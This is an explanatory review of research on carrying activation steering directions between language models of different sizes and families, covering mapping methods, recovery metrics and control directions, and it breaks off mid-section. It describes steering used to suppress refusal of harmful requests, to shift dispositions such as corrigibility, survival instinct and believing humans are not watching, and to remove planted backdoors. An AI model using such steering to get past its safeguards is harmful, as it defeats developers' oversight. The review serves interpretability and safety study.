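# Transfer of trait steering directions across language model families and sizes

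## What a steering direction is and how it is carried to another model

A steering direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that changes how a language model behaves when someone adds it to the model's internal state. Researchers have found directions that make a model refuse more requests, answer more truthfully or flatter its user. They normally find each one in a single model, by comparing the model's internal state on examples of a behavior with its state on examples of the opposite. Since 2023, several groups have tried to transfer such directions from a small model to a large one, from one developer's series of models (a family, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma) to another's, and from a model that only predicts text to the assistant its developer trained from it.

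Transfer is useful in practice because small models take little compute to study, and a direction that transfers does not have to be found again in the new model. It is also of theoretical interest because, if a direction from one model has the same effect in another, the two models may organize the trait in a similar way. Below, the source model is the one in which researchers find a direction, and the target model is the one that receives it. The native direction is the one found in the target model itself for the same trait.

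The example throughout is sycophancy, which Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) define in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* as a tendency to agree with users' beliefs whether or not they are true.

### The residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block (MLP) processes the result, and both outputs go on top of what was there. For layer $\ell$,

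$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1})\big).$$

This running vector is the residual stream, an idea for which papers on steering usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Changing the stream at layer 13 therefore alters the input of every later layer, and through them the choice of the next token, without changing the model's weights.

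### The difference of means

An early recipe, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used two prompts, one for the wanted property and one for its opposite, for instance love and hate. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts became the steering vector. One pair is a noisy basis for a vector, because two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead:

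$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right).$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer when the $i$-th text shows the trait, and $a_i^{-}$ is the vector when it shows the opposite. The steering direction is the mean of the $a_i^{+}$ minus the mean of the $a_i^{-}$. For sycophancy, the texts were two-option questions in which a user reveals an opinion. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, which either sides with the user or does not, so the subtraction cancels what they share.

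To steer, they added a multiple of the vector at every token position after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the trait and a negative one away from it. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea when twice the sycophancy vector was added at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when the same amount was subtracted. GPT-4 rated the answers to 50 open-ended test questions for sycophancy on a scale up to 10. The average was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 at a multiplier of +1 and 0.26 at −1. These shifts are in the expected directions but small for a ten-point scale. On multiple-choice questions, the larger 13B model gave the sycophantic option a probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.56 after subtraction and 0.60 after addition, so steering in either direction lowered it.

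Adding a vector to the residual stream is easy, but the layers above are not linear, so nothing in the architecture guarantees that a larger $\alpha$ will have a larger effect on behavior. Chen and colleagues tested difference-of-means steering for sycophancy on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets. The rank correlation between steering strength and effect averaged −0.12, close to the zero expected if the two were unrelated. In Gemma, honesty rose at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and partly recovered at the maximum. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no incentive to tune this one generously. Still, an effect at one strength in one model is weak evidence about a direction.

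Papers also use the label "sycophancy" for different contrasts. Panickssery and colleagues used opinions on politics and on language-technology research. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief and the model either endorses or corrects it. Chen and colleagues used exam questions in which the user leans toward an option other than the model's own choice, and they arranged the options so that both texts in a pair end in the same letter. They also cite earlier findings that agreeing with users and praising them have separate directions. Two papers' "sycophancy directions" may therefore differ because of the examples used, apart from any difference between the models.

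### Why copying the vector fails

The most obvious obstacle is that models can differ in width, and vectors of different lengths cannot be added. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has a residual stream of 512 numbers, while models of around ten billion parameters have several thousand.

Equal width does not solve the problem, because the models' axes also differ. Rotating every vector in a model's residual stream, and rotating the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged (ignoring details of normalization). Sycophancy therefore need not correspond to the same coordinates in two models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, which they tentatively attributed to the Adam optimizer. But a coordinate that stands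 out in two models may still represent different things in each.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how far the axes differ in the simplest case, nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. McCann fitted the best rotation between pairs of copies on the same text and measured its distance from no rotation. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives 32.00. McCann then copied steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one copy to the others without any correction. The vectors disturbed the receiving models' predictions between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the original's. The measure records only the size of the change in the output, so the result shows that the vectors pushed in a wrong direction but not that they reversed the trait. The paper is a single-author preprint on very small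 models, and McCann names models above ten billion parameters as the open test.

A third difference is the scale of the models' activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports typical residual-stream lengths of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B at the layers studied. A steering vector large enough to overwhelm the Llama model would have almost no effect on the Gemma model. Experimenters therefore express steering strength relative to the length of the target model's own activations.

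Models with a common ancestor are the exception. Panickssery and colleagues moved vectors from the base version of Llama 2 to its chat version without a map, because the chat version's training had started from the base version's weights and so from the same axes.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two models, A and B, each have a residual stream with only two numbers. In model A, the first number represents sycophancy and the second represents formality, so A's sycophancy direction is (1, 0). Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so wherever A has the state $(x, y)$, B has $(-y, x)$, and B's sycophancy direction is (0, 1).

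Suppose someone copies (1, 0) directly into B. The state (1, 0) in B corresponds to (0, −1) in A, so adding the copied vector makes B less formal but leaves its sycophancy, the intended target, unchanged.

To find the rotation one needs no knowledge of what any axis means. It is enough to run both models on the same neutral texts and record the states:

| Text | State in A | State in B |
|---|---|---|
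| Weather report | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Recipe | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Train timetable | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) |

Between the recipe and the weather report, A's state changes by (3, 0) and B's changes by (0, 3). Any linear map that fits both texts must therefore send (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is B's sycophancy direction, even though no text in the table is about flattery. The texts do have to differ along A's first axis. If all three had the same first coordinate, they would not determine where the map sends (1, 0), so the choice of texts matters a great deal in real experiments.

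### Fitting the map

With real models the procedure is the same, only larger. Researchers choose a layer in each model, usually at a similar relative depth, run both models on thousands of texts and take the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences, with no labels for any trait. They then looked for a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $b$ such that

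$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b,$$

where $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the two models' vectors for text $x$. Because $M$ can be rectangular, the models need not have the same width.

Ordinary least squares chooses the $M$ and $b$ with the smallest total squared error, $\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2$. Write the source activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target activations as the rows of $Y$, after subtracting the mean from each. The solution is

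$$M^\top = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

With fewer texts than dimensions, the inverse in the least-squares solution does not exist, and infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. More texts only partly solve the problem, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along many others, and least squares fits noise in those low-variance directions.

Ridge regression is the standard remedy. It adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squares of all the entries of $M$, and the solution becomes

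$$M^\top = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Large entries now cost something, so the map relies on a direction only as far as the data support it. If the source activations have a total squared spread $s$ along one of their principal axes, ridge keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the least-squares answer there. With $\lambda = 1$, an axis with spread 99 keeps 99 percent and an axis with spread 0.01 keeps about 1 percent. In the two-dimensional example, a penalty of 1 sends (1, 0) to roughly (−0.08, 0.83) in place of (0, 1). The carried direction is shorter, which rescaling repairs, and about five degrees off, which rescaling does not.

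The penalty has to be chosen using the data. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried values from 0.001 to 100 and kept the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, which is the error when each text is predicted with a map fitted on all the others. Sadeghi and Becker chose theirs on 3,200 held-out texts.

The orthogonal Procrustes method is stricter, allowing only rotations and reflections, so the map preserves every length and angle. One computes the cross-covariance of the centered activations, $Y^\top X$, factors it by singular value decomposition as $U S V^\top$, and takes $M = UV^\top$. In the toy example this returns the 90-degree rotation exactly. The method suits McCann's case of separately trained copies of one architecture, and it is harder to overfit than an unconstrained matrix. It cannot represent a map that stretches some directions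 more than others, as a map between unrelated models might. Sadeghi and Becker extended it to models of unequal width but used it only as a check on their ridge maps.

The constant $b$ matters for mapping a state and drops out for a direction. Let $\mu^{+}$ be the source's mean activation on sycophantic examples and $\mu^{-}$ its mean on the others. The map sends them to $M\mu^{+} + b$ and $M\mu^{-} + b$, and the difference is

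$$(M\mu^{+} + b) - (M\mu^{-} + b) = M(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}) = Mv.$$

If B's states in the example are also shifted by (10, −4), A's two means, (3, 0) and (2, 0), map to (10, −1) and (10, −2), and their difference is still (0, 1). Applying the full map, including the shift, to the direction itself would give (10, −3), which is mostly offset. To transfer a steering direction, one therefore multiplies it by $M$ alone, rescales the result to unit length and adds it at a strength suited to the target. A probe, a linear score that reads a trait from activations without changing them, needs a different rule that uses the map in the opposite direction.

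In practice, maps fit only moderately well. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral text, but 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that they wanted to study. When a carried direction underperforms, the models may represent the trait differently, or the map may be poor in that region of activation space. Success is informative because the map is fitted without the trait's labels. If the carried direction works in the target, the two models must already have been using corresponding directions for the trait.

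### Recovery and control directions

Changing the target's behavior at all is a low bar. The useful comparison is with the native direction, and most transfer studies now report some version of recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

$E$ measures the behavior, such as the percentage of requests the model refuses, and $E_0$ is its value without intervention. A recovery of 1, or 100 percent, means the carried direction changes the behavior as much as the target's own direction does.

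Armstrong and colleagues added refusal directions to ten target models and counted refusals of harmless requests. Without steering, the models refused 2 percent of requests. At a strength of 0.4 (as a share of the target's typical activation length), they refused 66 percent with their own directions and 45 percent with directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. Recovery is therefore (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or about 67 percent. Their summary figure for the same kind of map is 54 percent, because they set the strength separately for each target and average over pairs of models. Since recovery depends on such choices, a ten-point difference between two papers may not reflect a difference in how well the directions transfer.

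The ratio is also misleading when the native direction has little effect. In the 13B Llama 2 result above, adding the native sycophancy vector moved the score from 0.63 to 0.60. A carried direction that raised it to 0.66, as a sycophancy direction should, would have a recovery of −100 percent. Armstrong and colleagues exclude any target whose own direction raises refusal by less than 30 percentage points. This is sensible, but it means their averages describe only models that are easy to steer.

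A high recovery does not establish that the direction itself caused the effect. A large enough push in any direction can change a model's usual answer, particularly where the model was undecided. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward saying that they did not know the answer to trivia questions. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, the intended direction raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so almost a third of the apparent effect in Qwen did not depend on the intended direction.

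Armstrong and colleagues use three controls of the same size as the real direction:

- a random direction in the target's space, which shows what any push of that size does;
- a random direction with its component along the native direction removed, so that it cannot succeed through accidental overlap;
- a random direction from the source's space, carried through the map, which shows whether the map turns any input into something potent.

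The last control, a random direction put through the map, is easy to leave out and probably the most informative. A map fitted on real activations tends to send everything toward directions that the target model uses heavily, and steering along those may change behavior more than steering along an arbitrary direction. In the refusal example, the mapped random direction produced 3 percent refusals, a recovery of under 2 percent, so the effect was specific to the carried directions.

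"The same size" usually means equal length, but it can also mean an equal side effect. Sadeghi and Becker use the second meaning, and measure the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. This makes the comparison fairer, because no direction looks good just by disturbing the model more, but it requires extra measurements.

### Looking alike, reading and producing

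Experiments on transfer offer three kinds of evidence, which papers do not always distinguish. One is resemblance, meaning how closely the mapped direction matches the target model's native one. Researchers measure it by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), which is easy to compute but is weak evidence about behavior. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, within single models. The vectors for selected critical roles had low cosine similarity to the sycophancy vector, yet they reduced sycophancy 68 percent as much as that vector did in a Gemma model and 98 percent as much in a Qwen model. Directions with low cosine similarity can therefore have similar effects, and high cosine similarity is likewise not enough to conclude that a direction works.

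Another kind of evidence is whether a probe carried over from the source model can distinguish sycophantic text from honest text in the target. Success shows that the target contains the information and that the map finds it, but not that the target uses it when generating text. The direction that detects a trait best can be weaker at steering, even within a single model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected truthful answers shifted the model's preference for them only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference-of-means direction did when their side effects were equal.

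A carried direction works for steering if it makes the target model show more of the trait, such as sycophancy, than control directions do. In the same study, carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the native probe's above-chance accuracy, while carried steering directions reached 44 to 93 percent of the native effect and fell below the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. With three models and overlapping pairs, this is only a tendency, and the map between models may have caused some of the loss. Still, a successful probe transfer cannot replace a steering experiment.

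The question is therefore how much of a trait direction's effect on behavior remains after transfer to a model of another size, family or stage of training, and how much of that effect a control direction would match. Two larger claims depend on the answer. One is that language models converge on shared representations. The other is that dispositions resembling values come from learning to model language in general, not from a particular developer's alignment training.

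## From small to large models of the same family

Transfer should be easiest within one family because its models usually share a tokenizer and tend to be trained on similar data. With a shared tokenizer, experimenters can feed both models the same tokens and pair their activations position by position. The evidence is still uneven, mostly because few of the experiments include control directions.

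### Carrying a preference for certain words

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, made an early transfer of this kind, working at the very end of the model. A language model stores an output vector $e_v$ for each word $v$ in its vocabulary. It scores the word as a continuation by the dot product $c^\top e_v$, where $c$ is the final residual-stream vector. Their method, LM-Steer, adds a term to that score:

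$$c^\top (I + \varepsilon W)\,e_v = c^\top e_v + \varepsilon\, c^\top W e_v.$$

$W$ is a learned square matrix and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. Training adjusts $W$ so that the model gives high probability to texts with the wanted property at $+\varepsilon$ and to texts with the opposite property at $-\varepsilon$. The bonus or penalty that $W$ gives each word depends on the context, whereas adding a steering direction to $c$ would change each word's score by the same amount in every context.

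The extra term refers to the source model's vectors, so it is meaningless in another model until someone translates it. Han and colleagues fitted a matrix $H$ that turns the target's word vectors $e'_v$ into the source's, using 4,000 common words that both vocabularies contain. Substitution then gives

$$c^\top W e_v \approx (Hc')^\top W (He'_v) = c'^\top (H^\top W H)\, e'_v,$$

and the target can use $H^\top W H$ as its own steering matrix without any training. For GPT-2 large, $W$ has 1,280 rows and columns. For the smallest GPT-2, which is 768 wide, $H^\top W H$ has 768. Note that $H$ runs from the target to the source, the reverse of the map that carries a steering direction.

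The substitution assumes that $H$ also translates the context vector $c'$, although $H$ was fitted only on word vectors. This would follow if $H$ were a rotation, but the fit does not require it to be one. The transferred matrix made generation unstable at the usual strength, and Han and colleagues reduced it to a tenth of that value.

A steering matrix $W$ learned on GPT-2 large to reduce toxic language also reduced toxicity in every model it was transferred to, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from other developers. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of 25 short continuations of each prompt from 0 to 1, and the highest score for each prompt was averaged over prompts. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.527 without steering, 0.296 with a matrix learned on that model and 0.307 with the transferred one, so the transferred matrix achieved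 about 95 percent of the reduction. The gap was larger for GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.215 with its own matrix and 0.308 with the transferred one.

Han and colleagues did not transfer a random matrix for comparison. The property they transferred is also shallow. The words that $W$ affects most are insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", and they say the method suits conditions related to wording. The experiment is good evidence that models' vocabularies line up well enough to transfer a preference for certain words, but it does not show that a disposition transfers.

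### A map fitted on the vocabulary alone

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used the same alignment of vocabularies to transfer steering directions that act in the middle layers. To check how well the vocabularies align, they first computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 token vectors within each model, then correlated these similarities between models. Correlations were high among GPT-2 models and among Llama 3 models, despite their different widths. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output vectors for tokens, correlations were high only for the output vectors. Correlations were low among Gemma 2 models.

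The method, Emb2Emb, takes the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in both models, fits a least-squares map from the source's to the target's, and multiplies the steering direction by it. Fitting the map doesn't require running either model on any text. Lee and colleagues argue that the map can also work on middle-layer activations because a vector added to the residual stream stays in the sum up to the last layer, so part of its effect is to favor the words whose output vectors it resembles. For example, in the 3B Llama, the words nearest to the native direction for preferring immediate rewards include "straightforward" and "simple", and those nearest to the direction carried over from the 8B model include "straightforward" and "immediate".

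They steered Llama 3 8B with directions from the 1B and 3B models, and the 3B model with directions from the 1B and 8B. The directions and two-option questions follow the contrastive recipe of Panickssery and colleagues, and cover seven behaviors:

- coordination with other AIs
- corrigibility, here agreeing to changes in the model's own goals
- myopic reward, a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later
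- survival instinct
- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination

The first four come closest to value dispositions, because their questions concern goals and preferences. Sycophancy and refusal are ways of treating a user, and hallucination is a failure of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues report that transferred directions followed the same trend as native ones "in most cases" as steering strength varied. They show this with curves but give no recovery figures and do not discuss which behaviors were exceptions. The paper therefore supports the general claim that transfer works within Llama 3, but not a ranking of behaviors, such as corrigibility transferring better than hallucination. Following the native curve is also a weak test when that curve is nearly flat, as it was for sycophancy in the 13B Llama 2, because a transferred direction with no effect would match it well.

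The GPT-2 experiments subtracted toxicity directions while each model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. In most cases, the transferred directions again reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. The steering strength was 20 for the three smaller models and 4 for the largest.

Lee and colleagues do not describe testing a random direction, transferred or not, in either family. They also steered only in the two families whose vocabularies align well, so they did not test steering with this map in Gemma 2.

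### Maps between hidden states

Two other groups worked on Gemma 2 and fitted the map on activations. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that if two models share a tokenizer and have trained on the same data, there are layers in each between which a linear map plus a constant approximately converts activations:

$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p.$$

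One proposed explanation for why steering directions transfer from small to large models is that all such models learn a universal set of features. On this account, each model compresses the features by projecting them linearly onto its own smaller space. Transferring a direction then means undoing the source model's compression and applying the target model's.

The argument has a gap because the source model's compression discards part of the universal space, and no linear map can restore it. The equation holds exactly only if the target uses nothing outside what the source keeps. This is unlikely when the source is small and the target is large, so the hypothesis is more plausible for traits that small models already represent well.

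Bello and colleagues support the framework with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They took dictionaries of 16,384 vectors for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, fitted a linear map from the 9B dictionary to the 2B one, and got an error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. This is weaker than it looks. If each dictionary vector has length 1, as is usual, the whole 2B dictionary has length $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. Fitting 3,584 unrelated columns to it would by chance leave an error of about

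$$128\sqrt{1 - 3584/16384} \approx 113.$$

The reported error is no better than that. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger. A poor fit is also to be expected, because separately trained autoencoders list their features in different orders and the fit assumes the same order.

The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues trained the map on 10 million tokens. These came from The Pile, a large public collection of text, except that for the instruction-tuned models a third came from real chatbot conversations. They aimed for layers at a similar relative depth, but their list of training runs gives layer 20 for both models, about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and half of the way through the 9B.

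They also applied the full map to each direction $v$, giving $Av + p$, although the constant $p$ should drop out for a direction. Including it adds the same vector to every mapped direction, whatever the behavior. That would normally make transfer worse, so it does not explain their positive results, but steering with $p$ alone would have shown how much of any effect came from the constant.

Bello and colleagues first steered simple behaviors (writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and answering in French) and then refusal. For refusal, they used the difference between mean activations on 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful ones to try to make the instruction-tuned models comply with harmful requests. They report that carried and native directions had the same effect, whichever of the two models supplied the direction. Each point on their curves averages 15 answers, so its standard error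 can be as large as 13 percentage points, which would hide moderate differences. GPT-4.1 graded whether each answer was harmless, not whether the model refused, so an answer that steering had reduced to nonsense could count as harmless.

Bello and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covers 13 dispositions. They steered Gemma 2 9B with its own direction and with the one from the 2B model. Each question's score is the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the answer that shows the trait, minus its logit for the answer that does not. They correlated the two sets of scores across questions at each steering strength.

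| Disposition | Mean correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that humans are not watching it | 0.98 | 0.009 |
| Narcissism | 0.97 | 0.013 |
| Would use physical force for benevolent goals | 0.96 | 0.013 |
| Subscribes to average utilitarianism | 0.92 | 0.032 |
| Subscribes to deontology | 0.92 | 0.034 |
| Self-awareness (as a web-trained GPT) | 0.91 | 0.041 |
| Opposes LGBTQ rights | 0.89 | 0.005 |
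| Believes AI is no existential threat | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| Openness | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| Self-awareness (as a good text model) | 0.83 | 0.049 |
| Self-awareness (as a text model) | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Corrigibility | 0.81 | 0.042 |
| Myopic reward | 0.73 | 0.096 |

A correlation across questions does not measure recovery, so these results for value dispositions are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose three questions have scores of −2, 0 and 3 without steering, the native direction raises each score by 0.2, and the carried direction has no effect. The correlation between the two sets of steered scores is then exactly 1 and the mean squared error is 0.04, which is in the middle of the reported range, yet the recovery is zero. Both sets follow the same pattern because the questions differ so much from one another. High agreement would be convincing if the native effect were large or if a random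 direction gave a much lower figure, but Bello and colleagues report neither the size of the native effect nor a random-direction figure with these correlations.

### Two peaks behind one average

The other Gemma study, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), gives native and carried results separately for every behavior. It is by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied sycophancy. Stitching means running the first layers of one model, mapping the activation to another model, and finishing the computation there. They trained a map from the small model to the large one together with a map back, on ordinary web text, with a penalty whenever mapping an activation in either direction and back did not return the original. They chose the pair of layers that measured as most nearly linearly related, which for Gemma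 2 were layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B.

The stitched models show how much such a map loses. The average next-token prediction loss is 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B. Starting in the 2B and finishing in the 9B gave a loss of 3.28, and the reverse gave 2.73, both worse than either model alone. A small model's activation does not contain everything a large model's later layers need, as the gap in the universal-feature argument would suggest.

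For steering they chose response language. They took the difference in mean activation between English text and its translation into one of 20 European languages, carried it with the matrix alone and no constant, and scaled it to unit length. They then set the component of the activation along the direction $v$ to a fixed value:

$$h' = h + \big(\bar z - h\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average component on text in the wanted language, which Chen and colleagues recomputed in the target model. They tested whether the model answered 163 English prompts in that language. Without steering, it did so at most 1 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers in the wanted language for half of the 20.

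| Language | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 | 76 | 63 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

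German transfers almost completely, while Czech hardly transfers at all. Chen and colleagues measured transfer as the carried direction's performance divided by the native direction's, limited to between 0 and 1, and the ratios cluster near 0 and 1.

Any single average is misleading because a carried direction usually works either well or hardly at all. Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's native directions succeed 32 percent of the time and those carried over from the smaller model 22 percent, which suggests a recovery of about 70 percent. But four languages (French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese) raise that figure, because there the carried direction works and the native one mostly fails. Among only the eight languages in which the native direction reaches at least 30 percent, a cutoff similar to the rule Armstrong and colleagues use, recovery falls to 38 percent. Within those eight, recovery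 is 98 percent for German, 86 for Spanish, 39 for Swedish, 22 for Danish, and 5 or less for the other four.

The ratio is also misleading when both directions have little effect. The paper's definition counts Polish and Romanian as cases of perfect transfer. But the native and carried directions each produced Polish in about 1 percent of answers, and the carried direction produced Romanian in 1 percent while the native one produced it in none.

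Chen and colleagues found that transfer works better for languages that are more common in web text. Transfer fails for Greek, more likely because of the map between the models than because the small model lacks a usable Greek direction. The 2B model's own direction gives 85 percent Greek answers and the 9B model's own gives 87 percent, but the direction mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model gives 4 percent. The map was trained on little Greek, so it had little data on how the two models' Greek directions correspond. A failed transfer of a trait direction therefore does not show that the two models represent the trait differently.

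Chen and colleagues also transferred directions for following format instructions between the instruction-tuned Gemma models. The results were weaker, and no transferred direction did better than the native one. They again suspect the map's training text. The directions came from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, but the map's training text didn't include the special markers that structure a chat. Bello and colleagues included chat data when training their map between instruction-tuned models, which may be one reason their refusal result looks better.

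In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also found the two-peaked pattern at the level of individual sparse autoencoder features, this time between two GPT-2 models. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, then called features structural if they stayed active across all versions and semantic if they didn't. They then compared how much each feature contributed to next-token predictions in the two models. Structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to carry over either well or badly. A trait such as sycophancy is presumably closer to the semantic kind.

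None of the language experiments uses a random direction as a control. This omission matters less than it would for yes-or-no questions, because a random direction is very unlikely to make a model answer 62 percent of English prompts in Portuguese. The control is much more important for behaviors that the model already shows part of the time.

### A reasoning habit in models of up to 235 billion parameters

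Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, studied such a behavior and did run the control. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, often stopping to check their work in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko looked for a direction that would shorten the reasoning by making the model continue without stopping to check.

The direction comes from Qwen3-1.7B and from an unusual procedure. Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild an activation from such a description. At 35 points in a single math solution where the model was about to doubt itself, he edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution in place of a check. The direction, $N$, is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original descriptions. During generation he added it at paragraph breaks, after the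 first 256 tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,N.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as the activation itself, which makes the random-direction control especially important.

He carried $N$ to larger Qwen3 models using ridge regression maps, fitted on the models' activations for the same text at layers about 70 percent of the way through each model. He applied each map's matrix to $N$ and left out the constant term. The two largest targets are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token (22 billion of the 235 billion in the largest). The main test used 400 math questions, with the following results.

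| | 1.7B (source) | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength $\alpha$ | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Tokens saved with $N$ | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Tokens saved with the target's own difference-of-means direction | – | 26.7% | 25.9% | not run |
| Tokens saved with a random source direction, mapped | – | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Change in accuracy with $N$ (percentage points) | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

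With $N$, paragraphs of doubt fell by 88 to 92 percent. Random directions put through the same maps made the answers longer in all three targets. (The 235B figure for the random direction comes from the questions used for tuning.) The shorter answers with $N$ therefore come from the direction itself, not from the map or the steering strength. This is the clearest demonstration of specificity among the within-family experiments described here.

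Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each target model. Among the strengths that preserved accuracy on the tuning questions, he picked the one whose saving came closest to the source model's. The savings are nearly equal across sizes partly because of this procedure, so they do not show that the direction is equally potent at every size.

There is also no strict recovery figure for $N$, because a native $N$ would require new describing and rebuilding models for each target. The closest available comparison is a difference-of-means direction built from the target's own activations, and the transferred $N$ saved more tokens than that direction in the 8B and 30B models. The only like-for-like comparison is in the 8B model, where the source's difference-of-means direction saved 22.0 percent of tokens and the model's own saved 26.7 percent, a recovery of 82 percent. At 235 billion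 parameters, Vitenko tested only $N$ and a random direction, so the largest transfer has a specificity control but no native comparison.

The unwanted effects of the direction appeared in the larger models too. The 8B, 30B and 235B models already solved 98 to 99 percent of the 400 questions, so damage was hard to see there. On 128 harder competition problems, steering with $N$ lowered accuracy by 7.0 points in the source and by 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points in the three targets, while saving only 11 to 23 percent of tokens. Harder problems probably need more of the checks that the direction suppresses, although Vitenko did not separate this from other effects of steering. To spare the useful checks in the source model, Vitenko tried building the direction only from redundant ones and switching it off when a probe predicted a useful one, but neither improved the trade-off between accuracy and tokens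 saved.

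## Between families: concepts, refusal and planted backdoors

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so researchers pair their activations text by text, at the last token, rather than position by position. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this pairing to transfer directions for 11 concepts between Llama and Qwen models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred refusal and the removal of behaviors they had planted in the models. Both groups fitted their maps on the same data that defined the behavior, which strongly affects what the results mean.

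### Eleven concepts in three chat models

Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, and tested transfer in both directions between each pair. Only the pairs that include Qwen2 cross families. The two Llama models belong to the same family, though Meta pretrained them separately.

Seven of the concepts are the behaviors that Lee and colleagues steered, with the two-option questions of Panickssery and colleagues. The other four, fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear, come from earlier work on "representation engineering" by Zou and colleagues (2023). The direction is a difference of means for the first seven concepts and a first principal component for the other four. That component is the axis along which the differences between paired prompts (such as instructions to pretend to be happy or sad) vary most.

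The effects need different yardsticks:

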